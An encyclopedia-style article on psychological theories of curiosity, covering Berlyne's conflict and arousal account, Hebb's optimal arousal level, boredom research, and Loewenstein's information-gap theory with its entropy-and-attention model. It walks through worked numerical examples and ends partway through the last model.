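# Psychological theories of curiosity: optimal arousal, the information gap, and wanting versus liking

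## What a theory of curiosity has to explain

Curiosity is the desire for information for its own sake. It can lead a child to take a clock apart, or an adult to stop a film to look up an actor's age. The psychologist William James described it in 1899 as an impulse towards better cognition, and Ivan Pavlov observed his dogs stop what they were doing to turn towards an unexpected event. In *The psychology of curiosity*, the economist George Loewenstein (1994) identified two bursts of research, one in the 1960s, mostly about what lies behind curiosity, and one in the 1970s and 1980s, about how to measure it. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, report a newer growth of interest that includes neuroscience, but say the field still has no agreed definition of curiosity.

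Curiosity is a puzzle for the standard theory of decision-making, which gives information no value of its own. Golman and Loewenstein (2014) explain in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge* that, in this theory, people want information only to make better decisions. The value of an answer is how much more a person can expect to gain by deciding with it than without it. Suppose a ten-pound note lies in one of two boxes and a player may open only one. Guessing wins five pounds on average and knowing wins ten, so a reliable tip is worth up to five pounds. Once the player has chosen and cannot switch, the tip is worth nothing because there is no decision left to improve. The theory also gives most trivia answers no value, since people have no decisions to make with them.

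People will give up tokens or time to learn the answers to trivia questions. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), gave ten students 50 trivia questions and 25 tokens, each of which bought one answer. Another 20 students had to wait 5 to 25 seconds to see an answer, and could give up and move on at any time. Both groups were more willing to use a token or wait when a question made them more curious, and the pattern held individually for 28 of the 30 students. Marvin and Shohamy, in *Curiosity and Reward* (2016), found much the same with 69 questions and delays of 10 to 30 seconds. Each additional point on a seven-point curiosity scale multiplied the odds of waiting by about five.

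People in these experiments gave up little to satisfy their curiosity. The tokens had no cash value, so a student who spent one gave up only another trivia answer. Marvin and Shohamy's session lasted an hour whatever people chose, so waiting did not make anyone leave later. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews stronger evidence from card games played for real money. Players could pay a small sum to see their cards early and learn whether they had won, and they did so even though seeing the cards could not change their winnings.

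### What counts as curiosity

The card games are a clear case of non-instrumental information, meaning information that cannot improve the seeker's decisions or rewards. Trivia is a less clear case, since an answer might be useful later, for example in a quiz. *To know or not to know* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes non-instrumental information as having no immediate use, though an animal can remember it and use it later. A desire for such information could well have evolved because knowledge tends to be useful in the long run. That would explain why people have the desire, but a person who wants to know which comet the Chinese first sighted in 240 BC is not thinking about whether the answer will be useful.

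Psychologists use "curiosity" for both a state and a trait. The state is a passing episode, such as when someone reads a question, wants the answer, and then either gets it or forgets about it. The trait is a lasting disposition to have frequent or strong episodes. "Curiosity" here means the state unless the trait is specified.

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto whose experiments shaped the 1960s research, drew two further distinctions. Epistemic curiosity is the desire for knowledge. Perceptual curiosity is the attraction to new sights, sounds and other stimuli, and animals have it too. Berlyne also separated specific exploration, the search for one missing piece of information, from diversive exploration, the search for any stimulation at all. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of curiosity.

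| | Specific | Diversive |
|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic** | Trying to find out who wrote a line of verse that has stuck in the mind | Leafing through an encyclopaedia on a wet afternoon |
| **Perceptual** | Going to the window to see what made the crash | Walking home by an unfamiliar street for a change of scene |

Berlyne (1970), in *Curiosidad y exploracion*, the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*, uses an experiment to support the division between specific and diversive exploration. People looked at two patterns, one more complex than the other, and then chose which to see again. They tended to choose the complex pattern if they had looked for a second or less, and the simple one if they had looked for three seconds or more. Berlyne infers that people still have something to find out after a glimpse, but that a longer look satisfies their curiosity, so they choose by taste.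 This assumes that three seconds is long enough to take in a pattern, which is plausible for simple figures.

Berlyne used the word "curiosity" only for the discomfort behind specific exploration and attributed diversive exploration to other causes. Later writers have used the word more loosely. For example, Kidd and Hayden and Kang and colleagues all refer to "diversive curiosity". The disagreement is partly about boredom. In an interview for Nautilus' *Curiosity depends on what you already know*, Loewenstein rejected what he called the very old view that boredom and curiosity are opposite ends of one scale, and compared boredom to the tingling of a foot after sitting on it too long.

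### The features of curiosity

Loewenstein complained that the theories of the 1960s overlooked curiosity's most striking features, including its intensity. The desire to know can be much stronger than the value of the answer warrants. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted a risk of electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked. Curiosity is also transient, and interest in a question that seemed urgent can vanish when the telephone rings. It is also associated with impulsive behaviour, as when a reader who had meant to enjoy a detective story turns to the last page.

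Curiosity also tends to end in disappointment. Golman and Loewenstein give the example of gossip, which people receive eagerly and soon forget. This disappointment can be measured with Marvin and Shohamy's method, in which participants rated their curiosity about each question and their satisfaction with its answer. Someone who rated their curiosity 4 and their satisfaction 2 had a shortfall of two points.

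Loewenstein had two larger objections. The older theories did not specify which situations arouse curiosity, so they could not predict which questions would make a person curious. They also did not adequately explain why people seek curiosity out, for example by buying crosswords and murder mysteries, which put them in a state of not knowing.

### The drive model and its paradox

That last fact is hard to explain with the drive model, the theory of motivation that psychologists had inherited. Its standard example is hunger. An animal that runs short of food has an unpleasant feeling and acts until it finds something to eat. Eating relieves the feeling, and the relief is a reward that makes the animal do the same next time. Berlyne recalls that in the 1930s and 1940s most theorists traced all behaviour to needs such as food, reproduction and safety from injury. Freud, and some behaviourists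 after him, went further and held that behaviour aims to keep stimulation as low as possible. Berlyne remarks that anyone who has had to look after an idle child must have doubted this.

Animal behavior gave more reasons for doubt. A hungry rat may explore something new before it settles down to eat, and monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles without a food reward. Many psychologists responded by adding curiosity to the list of drives. Zuckerman's *Theoretical Background* notes that this drive was unusual in arising from novel stimuli or tensions within the brain, whereas hunger comes from a bodily deficit that returns in cycles. The rest of the theory stayed the same. On this account, missing information is unpleasant, and the relief of finding the answer rewards the search.

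Berlyne had some early evidence for this version. His team showed people a blurred picture and let them press a key to replace it. A sharp version of the same picture worked better as a reward than a sharp picture of something else. If people had only wanted something clear to look at, the two should have worked equally well. The results were preliminary, but they fit the idea that clearing up a particular uncertainty is rewarding.

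If curiosity is an unpleasant lack, as the drive model holds, people should avoid becoming curious, yet they seek it out. The model can explain some of these cases, because people sometimes accept discomfort for the sake of the relief, as when they skip lunch before a feast. But it does not explain why people turn down relief when someone offers it. Someone who only wanted the discomfort to stop would take the answer, but Hsiung (2023) points out that people guard themselves against spoilers, and that curious participants in an earlier experiment often preferred a hint to the full answer.

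A satisfactory theory of curiosity has to explain why people seek curiosity out, as they do with crosswords, and why they also act to end it, by turning to the last page of a book or spending a token. The same person may do both with the same book. If curiosity were simply pleasant, the pleasure would explain the first behaviour, but it would be hard to see why anyone would choose to end it.

### How researchers measure curiosity

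Researchers usually measure curiosity by asking people how curious they are. Kang and colleagues had participants rate their curiosity about each question from 1 to 7 before seeing the answer, then rescaled the ratings against each person's own average, since people use such scales differently. Marvin and Shohamy collected ratings after the waiting task, so participants had to recall how curious they had been, and the answers they had sometimes already read may have coloured their memory. A low rating is also ambiguous, since, as *Curiosity and the desire for agency* observes, a person may lack curiosity because the answer does not interest them or because they already know it. People's predictions of their curiosity are worse than their ratings. According to *Metacognition of curiosity*, they underestimate how strongly non-instrumental information will attract them.

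Studying choices avoids relying on self-report, and it is the only option with animals and infants. But the motive behind a choice can remain unclear. Kidd and Hayden imagine a child who picks a risky door over a safe one, and who may be curious or may just like risk. A monkey that works for a look outside its cage may do so because it expects to see something useful.

Some experiments make people wait for information if they choose to see it. In *Curiosity or savouring*, participants saw a lottery (a vase of marbles, each worth some amount of money) and decided whether to wait for the outcome. Those who waited always saw it and those who declined never did, so the experiment could detect a wish not to know as well as a wish to know. But people may wait for reasons other than curiosity. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* reports that with trivia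 questions, the decision to wait depended on how important people thought the answer was as well as on how curious they were. With questions about COVID-19, the best model for predicting waiting included importance and confidence but not the curiosity rating.

The meaning of a long wait can depend on the experiment's design. In Kang and colleagues' study, people had to wait to get the answer, and they were willing to wait longer when they were curious. The 24 students in the third experiment of *Curiosity and the desire for agency* could ask for the answer whenever they liked, and they put off asking for longer when they were curious. Long waits went with high curiosity in both studies, but only Kang and colleagues' result shows that people will give up time to get information.

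Willingness to pay for information is an imperfect measure of curiosity. *Real or bogus*, a study of who falls for fraudulent emails, uses this measure. It found that 55% of participants would pay something to learn which of several lotteries had set their payoff, when knowing could no longer make any difference to them. But the study also notes that people tend to buy too much information in other experiments, on school choice, jury voting and auctions, so some of the 55% may have been willing to pay out of a general habit of finding things out. Someone who pays nothing may also be curious but careful with money.

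Questionnaires about how people generally feel and behave measure curiosity as a trait. They are useful for comparing people, but they cannot show why the same person badly wants one answer and ignores another.

### Entropy

Several theories make curiosity depend on how uncertain a person is, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

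H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely answers give one bit, and four give two bits. For equally likely answers that can be halved again and again, the number of bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one: a single question settles a coin toss, and two will identify the suit of a playing card. Entropy falls as the probabilities become lopsided. When one of two answers has a 90% chance of being right, less than half a bit remains (0.47), and when a person is certain, none does.

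Berlyne tested whether curiosity depends on the number of possible answers and how evenly probability is spread across them. People read literary quotations, each with two or three possible authors. Each name was listed with the number of teachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked it. People were more curious when there were three names rather than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly split.

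When researchers ask people how confident they are in a guess, they measure uncertainty about the guess, which can differ a good deal from uncertainty about the answer. Kang and colleagues measured it as P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the guess is right. Like entropy, this is greatest when P is 50% and zero when P is 0% or 100%. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. Entropy over the answers is 3.3 bits, but the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, so entropy over "right or wrong" is only 0.47 bits, the same as for someone who is 90% sure. A person with no idea of the answer therefore counts as very uncertain on the first measure and hardly uncertain on the second. Neither measure reflects how much the person cares about the answer. A coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty whether it is between strangers or for one's own house.

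### Four accounts

Berlyne and the psychologist Donald Hebb explained exploration by arousal, the general level of bodily and mental activation. They proposed that people try to keep arousal near a comfortable middle level, and that novelty, complexity and similar properties, which Berlyne called "collative variables", raise it. Loewenstein held that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice an information gap between what they know and what they want to know. Jordan Litman divided curiosity into an interest type, the anticipated pleasure of learning something new, and a deprivation type, the uncomfortable need for a particular missing fact. He linked these types to the distinction between liking and wanting in research on reward. The remaining view is that curiosity guides learning by drawing people towards whatever they can currently learn best.

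## Berlyne and the optimal arousal theories

Berlyne and Hebb disagreed about whether a mildly puzzled person is uncomfortable. In papers from 1954 and a book from 1960, Berlyne held that a puzzling stimulus raises arousal, that the rise is unpleasant, and that people explore to bring it down again. Hebb argued in 1955 that people enjoy moderate arousal and seek it when they have too little. The usual summary of the arousal theories, that people explore to keep arousal at a comfortable middle level, therefore fits Hebb better than Berlyne.

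### Collative variables

Berlyne wanted to know what makes a stimulus worth exploring. Psychologists had long studied physical properties, such as colour, brightness and loudness, and properties that connect a stimulus with food, injury or other matters of survival. Berlyne added a third group, which he thought influenced exploration more than the other two. He called these properties collative because people detect them by collating, or comparing, one thing with another. They include novelty, surprise, incongruity, complexity and variability. A knock at the door sounds the same at noon and at three in the morning, but it is much more surprising at three because the hearer compares it with what usually happens at that hour.

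One of Berlyne's experiments isolates novelty quite well. He showed people pairs of animal drawings for ten trials of ten seconds each. The drawing on one side stayed the same while the one on the other side kept changing. As the trials went on, people looked less at the repeated drawing and more at the new ones. The repeated drawing had not changed, so the loss of interest must have come from people's memory of it.

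### Conflict between responses

Berlyne thought that collative properties arouse curiosity by creating conflict. He reasoned that many processes can start in a brain at once, but the brain can only produce useful behaviour if it lets one continue and holds back the others. Choosing between them takes information from the senses and from memory. Without enough information, incompatible responses keep competing, and an animal that has to act quickly may do nothing useful. The animal therefore benefits from finding the missing facts.

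A "response" in this theory can be a mental act as well as a movement. In *The Curious U*, a review of seven theories about curiosity and knowledge, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) include recognising a face, thinking of an answer and predicting a result. A drawing of a lion with an elephant's head creates conflict because it prompts two names that cannot both be right.

Berlyne's measure of conflict multiplies the strength of the competing responses by the uncertainty about which will win:

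conflict = Ē × H

Here Ē is the mean strength of the responses and H is their entropy in bits. The calculation of H uses each response's share of the total strength as its probability. Suppose three people hear the question "Which planet is the hottest?" The strengths below are made up for illustration.

| | Responses | Mean strength | Entropy | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Four planets, each at 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 bits | 0.2 |
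| Person torn between two answers | Venus and Mercury, each at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.8 |
| Expert | Venus only, at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits | 0 |

The novice is the most uncertain of the three but feels little conflict, because no answer is strong. The expert has one strong answer and no competing one. Conflict is greatest for the person who knows enough to take two answers seriously but too little to choose between them. It falls if that person starts to favor one answer. With Venus at 0.8 and Mercury at 0.2, the mean strength is 0.5, the entropy is 0.72 bits and the conflict is 0.36. If curiosity rises with conflict, it should be strongest at an intermediate level of knowledge, a prediction that many later experiments have tested.

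Berlyne's own experiments support parts of the formula. In his experiment with literary quotations, he varied the entropy but did not separately vary how strongly each author's name appealed to the reader. His experiment with blurred pictures comes closer to testing both factors. In the preliminary results, a sharp picture worked best as a reward when it replaced one of intermediate blur. Berlyne suggested that at this degree of blur people begin to describe what they see in words without recognising any objects, so they can form many different guesses.

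The formula has the odd consequence that adding a third possibility can make a person more uncertain but less curious. Suppose the person torn between Venus and Mercury also has a faint inclination, of strength 0.1, to say Mars. The entropy rises to 1.26 bits, but the mean strength drops to 0.57, so the conflict falls from 0.8 to 0.72. Adding up the strengths instead of averaging them would avoid this.

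A more serious difficulty is that people can be very curious without any conflict, so although conflict may be enough to cause curiosity, it cannot be the only cause. Ten and colleagues give the example of a word on the tip of the tongue. The person remembers a good deal about the word, perhaps its first letter or where they last heard it. These memories don't conflict with one another, yet the urge to find the word is intense.

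### What Berlyne said about arousal and boredom

In *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960), Berlyne connected conflict to curiosity through arousal. Conflict raises arousal, high arousal is unpleasant, and information that settles the conflict lowers it. The relief then rewards the search. Berlyne recognised that this is close to the drive model. He wrote that the book ended by sketching a "highly modified form of drive-reduction theory", which would have surprised him when he first planned it.

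Boredom is hard to explain with a theory in which people always want less arousal, because bored people seem to have too little and to want more. Berlyne replied that bored people are highly aroused. He thought that monotonous surroundings weaken the control that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, normally has over the arousal system, so arousal rises. On this account, someone who leaves a dull room to look for something interesting is trying to calm down. Perkins (1981), in the doctoral thesis *The Nature and Origins of Boredom*, names Berlyne and Hebb as the source of the assumption that boredom comes from monotony and brings an unpleasant state of arousal.

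Berlyne's theory came to look like Hebb's because both include a best amount of stimulation. Berlyne believed that too much and too little stimulation are both unpleasant. But in 1960 he thought that arousal was lowest at the best amount of stimulation, whereas in Hebb's theory it is moderate.

Berlyne also had to explain why people enjoy roller coasters and jokes, which excite them. His answer in 1960 was the "arousal jag", a moderate rise in arousal followed by a quick drop. People put up with the rise because they expect to enjoy the drop. By 1971, in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology*, he had accepted that a moderate rise can be pleasant in itself. He now plotted pleasure as an inverted U against "arousal potential", the power of a stimulus to raise arousal. Ten and colleagues add that he came to rely less on arousal to explain curiosity, so that in the revised theory conflict leads to curiosity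 directly.

Later writers often combine these positions. For example, *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* credits Berlyne with the view that low arousal sets off exploration, which then brings arousal to a medium level. The 1966 article partly supports this reading. Berlyne wrote there that animals in diversive exploration look for something like the best amount of novelty or complexity, but he did not count diversive exploration as curiosity.

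### Hebb's optimal level

Hebb adopted the idea of arousal after giving up his earlier theory. In the 1940s he had argued that a living brain is always active and needs no drive to set it going. He changed his mind because of an experiment by his colleagues Bexton, Heron and Scott, who paid students 20 dollars a day to do nothing, and to see, hear and touch as little as possible. *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* (Hebb, 1955) reports that the students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then grew increasingly unhappy. Some asked repeatedly for a recording of an old stock-market report. One student who badly needed money left for hard labour at seven or eight dollars a day. The students also reported that after four or five hours they could no longer follow a connected train of thought, which should not happen if the brain keeps itself going.

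Hebb found an explanation in new research on the brain stem. Signals from the senses reach the cortex by two routes. A fast, direct route carries the details of what a person sees or hears. The other passes through a tangle of fibres in the brain stem, which scrambles the signals and spreads them widely. The scrambled signals no longer carry these details, but they keep the cortex alert enough to use the ones that arrive directly. Hebb identified this general alertness with drive, which he compared to an engine without a steering gear.

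Hebb then proposed that the effect of more arousal depends on how much there already is. When arousal is low, extra stimulation strengthens whatever the cortex is doing, so people tend to repeat the action that produced the stimulation. When arousal is high, extra stimulation disrupts that activity and sets off competing responses. People can therefore be drawn to a mild form of something that would repel them in a stronger form. Hebb thought this explained why people enjoy mild fear and frustration, and he marvelled at the trouble they take "to get into more trouble at the bridge table".

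| | Berlyne in 1960 | Hebb in 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotonous surroundings** | Arousal is too high | Arousal is too low |
| **A mild puzzle** | Raises arousal, which is unpleasant | Raises arousal, which is pleasant if it was low |
| **Finding the answer** | Lowers arousal, which is a relief | Lowers arousal, which is a relief only if it was too high |

The isolation experiment does not show which of the two columns is correct. Hebb reports what the students did and how they felt, but gives no measurement of their arousal. Berlyne could say that monotony over-aroused them and that the stock-market report calmed them.

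Hebb also admitted that only some mild threats and problems are attractive, and that the rules for telling which had still to be worked out. He did suggest that fear can come from a conflict between things an animal has learned. For example, a baby chimpanzee that happily greets two of its keepers may be terrified to see one of them wearing the other's coat, although neither the keeper nor the coat is new. Berlyne would have called the sight incongruous. Both men thought that conflict is arousing, but only Hebb thought that a little conflict could be enjoyable because it is arousing.

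The Yerkes-Dodson law, which writers often mention in support of Hebb's theory, is about performance. In 1908 the psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose the lighter of two boxes and shocked them when they chose wrongly. If the difference was easy to see, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. If it was hard to see, they learned fastest with moderate shocks. Later psychologists generalised this to the claim that people perform best at a moderate level of arousal, which *Pre-stimulus pupil-linked arousal enhances initial stimulus availability* describes as the typical pattern.

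Hebb's curve also describes performance. It plots how well a stimulus guides behaviour at different levels of arousal, and his evidence for the decline at high arousal comes from emergencies, in which only 12 to 25% of people responded intelligently. The curve cannot establish that people also prefer a moderate level of arousal. A chess player, for example, might play best when calm but enjoy the game most when excited.

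### Curiosity against anxiety

In 1994 the psychologists Charles Spielberger and Laura Starr developed the idea of an optimal level into a two-process model, in which exploration depends on the balance between curiosity, which is pleasant, and anxiety, which is unpleasant. A slightly strange object arouses mostly curiosity, and people approach it. As the object becomes stranger, anxiety grows until it outweighs curiosity, and people withdraw. Di Nocera, Finzi and colleagues (2014), in *The role of intrinsic motivations in attention allocation and shifting*, use the model as their example of an optimal arousal theory. They note that in such a theory, unlike in a drive theory, becoming curious is itself rewarding.

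Treating curiosity and anxiety as separate processes can explain behaviour that is puzzling on a single scale of arousal. A small child who meets a large dog may walk up to it, retreat behind a parent's legs and then come out for another look. If the child is both curious and anxious, a small change in either feeling can be enough to switch between approach and retreat. The model also implies that people will explore more when they are less anxious, even if what they are exploring stays the same.

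### Exploring without a question

The best argument for optimal arousal is that people often start exploring before they have any question in mind. They turn on the radio in a quiet house or wander around a town without looking for anything. If curiosity begins with conflict or missing information, something has to trigger it, and in these cases nothing has. *Piquing Curiosity*, a study of déjà vu and information-seeking, raises the same problem for drive theories. In Hebb's theory, people explore because their arousal is too low, and almost anything new will raise it.

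Animals do something similar. Hebb cites unpublished work by Mahut and Havelka, who gave rats a choice between a short, direct path to food and a longer, variable one on which they had to search. The rats very often took the longer path. Since both paths led to food, the search must have attracted them.

It is less clear that all this exploration is curiosity. Some of the isolated students could ask to hear a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. By the second or third hearing, the talk could have offered very little new information. These students wanted something to listen to, and it hardly mattered what they learned from it. If curiosity is the desire for information, the experiment is good evidence of a need for stimulation but weak evidence about curiosity. Berlyne's decision to keep diversive exploration separate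 therefore looks sensible.

### Why look for the answer?

The main objection to optimal arousal theories is that curious people seek answers. If moderate curiosity is pleasant, they should want to stay curious, because finding the answer ends the pleasant state. Di Nocera and colleagues write that gaining knowledge could then be counterproductive. A reader enjoying a detective story, for example, should put it down before the last chapter, but most readers go on to the end, and the curious students waited for their trivia answers.

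One reply is that people look for answers when their arousal has risen above the best level. Gustafsson, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Burdett (2024) restate the theory this way in *A shared "optimal-level of arousal"*. They suggest that low arousal favours diversive curiosity, which brings in more stimulation, and that high arousal favours specific curiosity, which solves problems and so simplifies a person's surroundings. On this account, the reader finishes the detective story because the suspense has raised their arousal too high.

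Gustafsson and colleagues also consider the setting. A person takes in an object and its surroundings together, so a strange toy may be welcome in a child's own bedroom but too much on the first day at a new school. In the studies they review, people and animals approached new things more readily in comforting company, and people did so in a happy mood, while stress drew them towards the familiar. One would expect this from Spielberger and Starr's model too, since company and good moods reduce anxiety. Ibáñez de Aldecoa, Burdett and Gustafsson argue in *Riding the elephant in the room* that how complex something is depends on the mental resources of the person looking at it. Berlyne had reported an example in infants, who preferred a moderately complex chequerboard at eight weeks and a more complex one, with 24 squares on each side, at 20 weeks.

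These additions make the theory more realistic but harder to test. The best level of stimulation now depends on setting, mood, age and ability, so a researcher who sees someone looking for an answer can always suppose that their arousal was too high. To test that explanation, an experiment would have to measure arousal before people choose, then check whether those above their best level look for answers and those below it look for new questions. The reply also fits poorly with the trivia experiments, because it seems unlikely that a student waiting 20 seconds to learn an obscure fact is overwhelmed.

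Pupil size is a rough measure of arousal, since pupils widen when people are aroused. In *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning*, participants' pupils widened more before the answers to questions they were very curious about if they had first made a prediction. The effect was modest, and it narrowly missed statistical significance when they had given an example instead. *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* found the same link among young adults looking at photographs, but a small link in the opposite direction among older adults. So curiosity seems to raise arousal in younger people. This fits both Berlyne and Hebb, because the studies do not show whether arousal had passed the level participants liked best.

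Another reply is that people enjoy the ups and downs of arousal and do not try to hold it steady. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* presents a mathematical model in which diversive and specific curiosity alternate, so that arousal rises and falls around its best level. This better describes keen readers of detective stories, who finish one and start another. But in the model, each kind of curiosity works by maximising a measure of information gained. Readers turn to the last chapter to learn something, and their arousal changes as a result. Once people want information for itself, we no longer need arousal to explain why they look for the answer.

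### Boredom as a separate state

Recent work on boredom suggests a different solution, in which boredom starts the search and curiosity takes over. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom drives people away from a situation that offers too little information but not towards anything specific, whereas curiosity draws them to a particular source. Their example is a patient in a waiting room who leafs through a magazine and then follows up an intriguing headline.

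According to Seiler and Dan, bored people find their attention drifting and time passing slowly, while curious people concentrate and time seems to go faster. They also describe boredom as unpleasant and curiosity as pleasant, although it is disputed whether curiosity is pleasant. They conclude that nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment, but a person who is easily bored can still be curious in general. Correlations between the two traits range from about −0.3 to +0.5. If boredom were simply the low end of a scale with curiosity above it, one would expect people who are often bored to be consistently less curious.

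The evidence on arousal in boredom doesn't fully fit either Hebb's theory or Berlyne's. Seiler and Dan call it mixed, because bored people report feeling agitated and empty at once. Hebb's theory predicts low arousal and Berlyne's predicts high arousal, and each seems to be right about part of the experience. Monotony may not be the essential cause of boredom either, since Perkins found in a series of experiments that physically monotonous stimulation was not necessary for it. Ten and colleagues report that tasks can bore people by being too hard as well as too easy. Someone who sits through a lecture in a language they barely understand gets plenty of new and complex stimulation, so on Hebb's theory they should be overwhelmed, if anything. They are more likely to be bored, because they can't make sense of it.

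Separating the two states greatly weakens the main objection. If the pleasant middle level belongs to relief from boredom, people have no reason to avoid the answer to stay curious. But optimal arousal then explains only the first part of the search. It can explain why the patient picks up a magazine, but not why one headline holds the patient's attention and the next does not.

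## Loewenstein's information-gap theory

In Loewenstein's theory, published in 1994, curiosity begins when something draws a person's attention to what they do not know. A reader who sees an intriguing headline, for example, notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know, and feels deprived until they have filled it. Loewenstein called this "cognitively induced deprivation".

### How a gap opens

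People become curious only about questions they are paying attention to. The size of the gap then depends on their reference point, which is how much they want to know about the question.

Loewenstein compared reference points for knowledge with those for wealth. People usually judge their income against their neighbours' rather than a billionaire's. Similarly, a supporter of a local football club may feel ignorant after missing one of its results but not mind missing every result in Peru.

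Bits can measure different pieces of knowledge on one scale, as money does for a car and a swimming pool. Loewenstein thought that both the absolute and the relative size of a gap matter. Someone who knows four of the five American states on the Pacific and someone who knows 49 of all 50 states are each missing one state, but the Pacific gap is larger because it is a fifth of the list rather than a fiftieth. Someone who knows 40 of the 50 is also missing a fifth, but that is ten states, so this gap is larger still.

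Measuring information in bits cannot capture everything that affects curiosity. Vivid details in a murder mystery make readers more curious, although they may not narrow down the suspects. Loewenstein thought that researchers could often ask people how curious they were instead of making an exact measurement.

### When the gap gets smaller

Loewenstein predicted that people can become more curious about a subject as they learn more, even though the gap shrinks, because knowledge also changes what they pay attention to. Someone who can name six of the 50 states thinks of the six they know, while someone who can name 47 thinks of the three that are missing. Somewhere in between, attention switches from what the person knows to what they don't, and curiosity rises sharply. It ends when they learn the last state, but it may start again if they raise their reference point and decide to learn the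 capitals too.

The information-gap theory predicts that people need some knowledge of a subject to be curious about it, and that they become more curious as they get close to the answer. Someone with a word on the tip of the tongue has almost closed the gap, which would explain the urge to find the word. Berlyne's conflict formula could not explain this urge.

Loewenstein included forgotten knowledge of this kind in a list of situations that arouse curiosity. The others are a question or riddle, a story that breaks off before the end, an event that violates an expectation, and seeing that someone else has the information, such as a stranger chuckling over a news article. The list partly addresses his complaint that older theories did not specify when people become curious.

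The theory implies that people who know little about a subject may also be the least curious about it, because they do not notice what they are missing. Loewenstein suggested having them guess an answer and then telling them whether they were right, since a wrong guess makes the gap in their knowledge hard to overlook.

He also predicted that people would most want information that could close a gap all at once. A single fact may solve what he called an insight problem, such as a riddle, while each fact adds only a little in an incremental problem, such as learning the state capitals.

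### The experiments of 1994

One of Loewenstein's experiments compared the two kinds of problem. People saw a grid of covered squares, which they could open one at a time. In one version the squares together hid a picture of a single animal, and in the other each square hid a different animal. People opened more squares in the first version. If they had mainly wanted novelty, they should have opened more in the second, where every square revealed something new. But the number of squares opened is an imperfect measure of curiosity, because someone who wants to see one whole animal has to open many squares in the first version and only one in the second.

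Another experiment used lists of states that followed a hidden rule. People preferred learning the rule behind a list of ten states to learning the rule behind a list of five. This fits the prediction, since one fact would explain twice as many items. The longer list also gave people more clues to the rule, so those who tried to work it out may have been closer to an answer.

*The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the third experiment, in which people made three wrong guesses at the easternmost US state. Those who got feedback after each guess were more curious about the answer than those who got it all at once. (The answer is Alaska, whose outlying islands cross the 180th meridian.) Both groups ended up knowing that all three guesses were wrong, so the timing of the feedback must have made the difference.

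Loewenstein's review also covers a school experiment in which some children worked in groups designed to produce disagreement and others in groups designed to produce consensus. In the disagreement groups, 45% of the children gave up their break to watch a film, compared with 18% in the consensus groups. Disagreement may have made the children aware of something they did not know. Berlyne's theory could explain the result just as well, because an argument presents a child with two incompatible answers.

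### Attention as a quantity

In the 1994 theory, attention determines which gaps people notice, but nothing in the theory says how much attention a gap will get. In 2018 Golman and Loewenstein published a mathematical version in which attention is a quantity. They assumed that people get utility, or well-being, directly from their beliefs, in proportion to how much they think about them. Leaving aside money and other material outcomes, the utility of a person's beliefs is

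u = w₁(V₁ − H₁) + w₂(V₂ − H₂) + …

with one term for each question the person is aware of. Here w is the attention that the question gets and H is the entropy of the person's beliefs about it. V is the valence of those beliefs, meaning how pleasant they are to think about, averaged over the answers that the person considers possible. A question that gets no attention adds nothing to the sum, however uncertain the answer.

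Attention to a question depends partly on its importance. Golman and colleagues define a question as important if a person's utility would vary a lot with the answer. People can find a question important even when they have no use for the answer, as when they wonder whether a friend's operation went well.

Salience is how strongly circumstances bring a question to mind. An exam result is more salient on the day of the exam than a month later, and it becomes salient again when a classmate gets their result. Theories based only on probabilities leave out salience. If two football matches go into extra time with the same odds, these theories predict equal curiosity about both, even if the viewer has watched one from the start and only just switched on the other.

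Surprise is the degree to which new information has changed a belief. The model measures it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one. When a person learns a definite answer they had given probability p, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. An answer they had given an even chance therefore brings one bit of surprise, and one they had given a one-in-eight chance brings three. Surprise wears off as the person gets used to the news.

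Curiosity, in this model, is the gain in utility that a person can expect from learning the answer if their attention stays the same. The pleasantness of the answer drops out of the calculation. Suppose someone thinks that good news, with a valence of +4, and bad news, with a valence of −4, are equally likely. Their average is zero before they find out. Afterwards they will have either +4 or −4, and the average of those is also zero. The only gain they can expect is the loss of uncertainty, so

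curiosity = attention × expected fall in entropy

If the answer settles the question completely, the fall is the whole of H. The attention weights below are made up for illustration.

| Question | Possible answers | Entropy | Attention | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four strangers won a race? | Four, equally likely | 2 bits | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Is a friend's new baby a girl or a boy? | Two, equally likely | 1 bit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
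| Was my last answer in the quiz right? | Two, one of them 90% likely | 0.47 bits | 1.0 | 0.47 |

The race is the most uncertain of the three but arouses the least curiosity. Someone who is 90% sure of their quiz answer still wants to know whether it is right more than who won the race, because the quiz question is on their mind.

The formula fits less easily with the prediction that people become more curious as a gap narrows. If attention stayed the same, every clue in a detective story would make the reader less curious, because it would reduce the entropy. Eight equally likely suspects give three bits of entropy, and a clue that clears six of them leaves one bit, so the reader's attention would have to more than triple for curiosity to rise.

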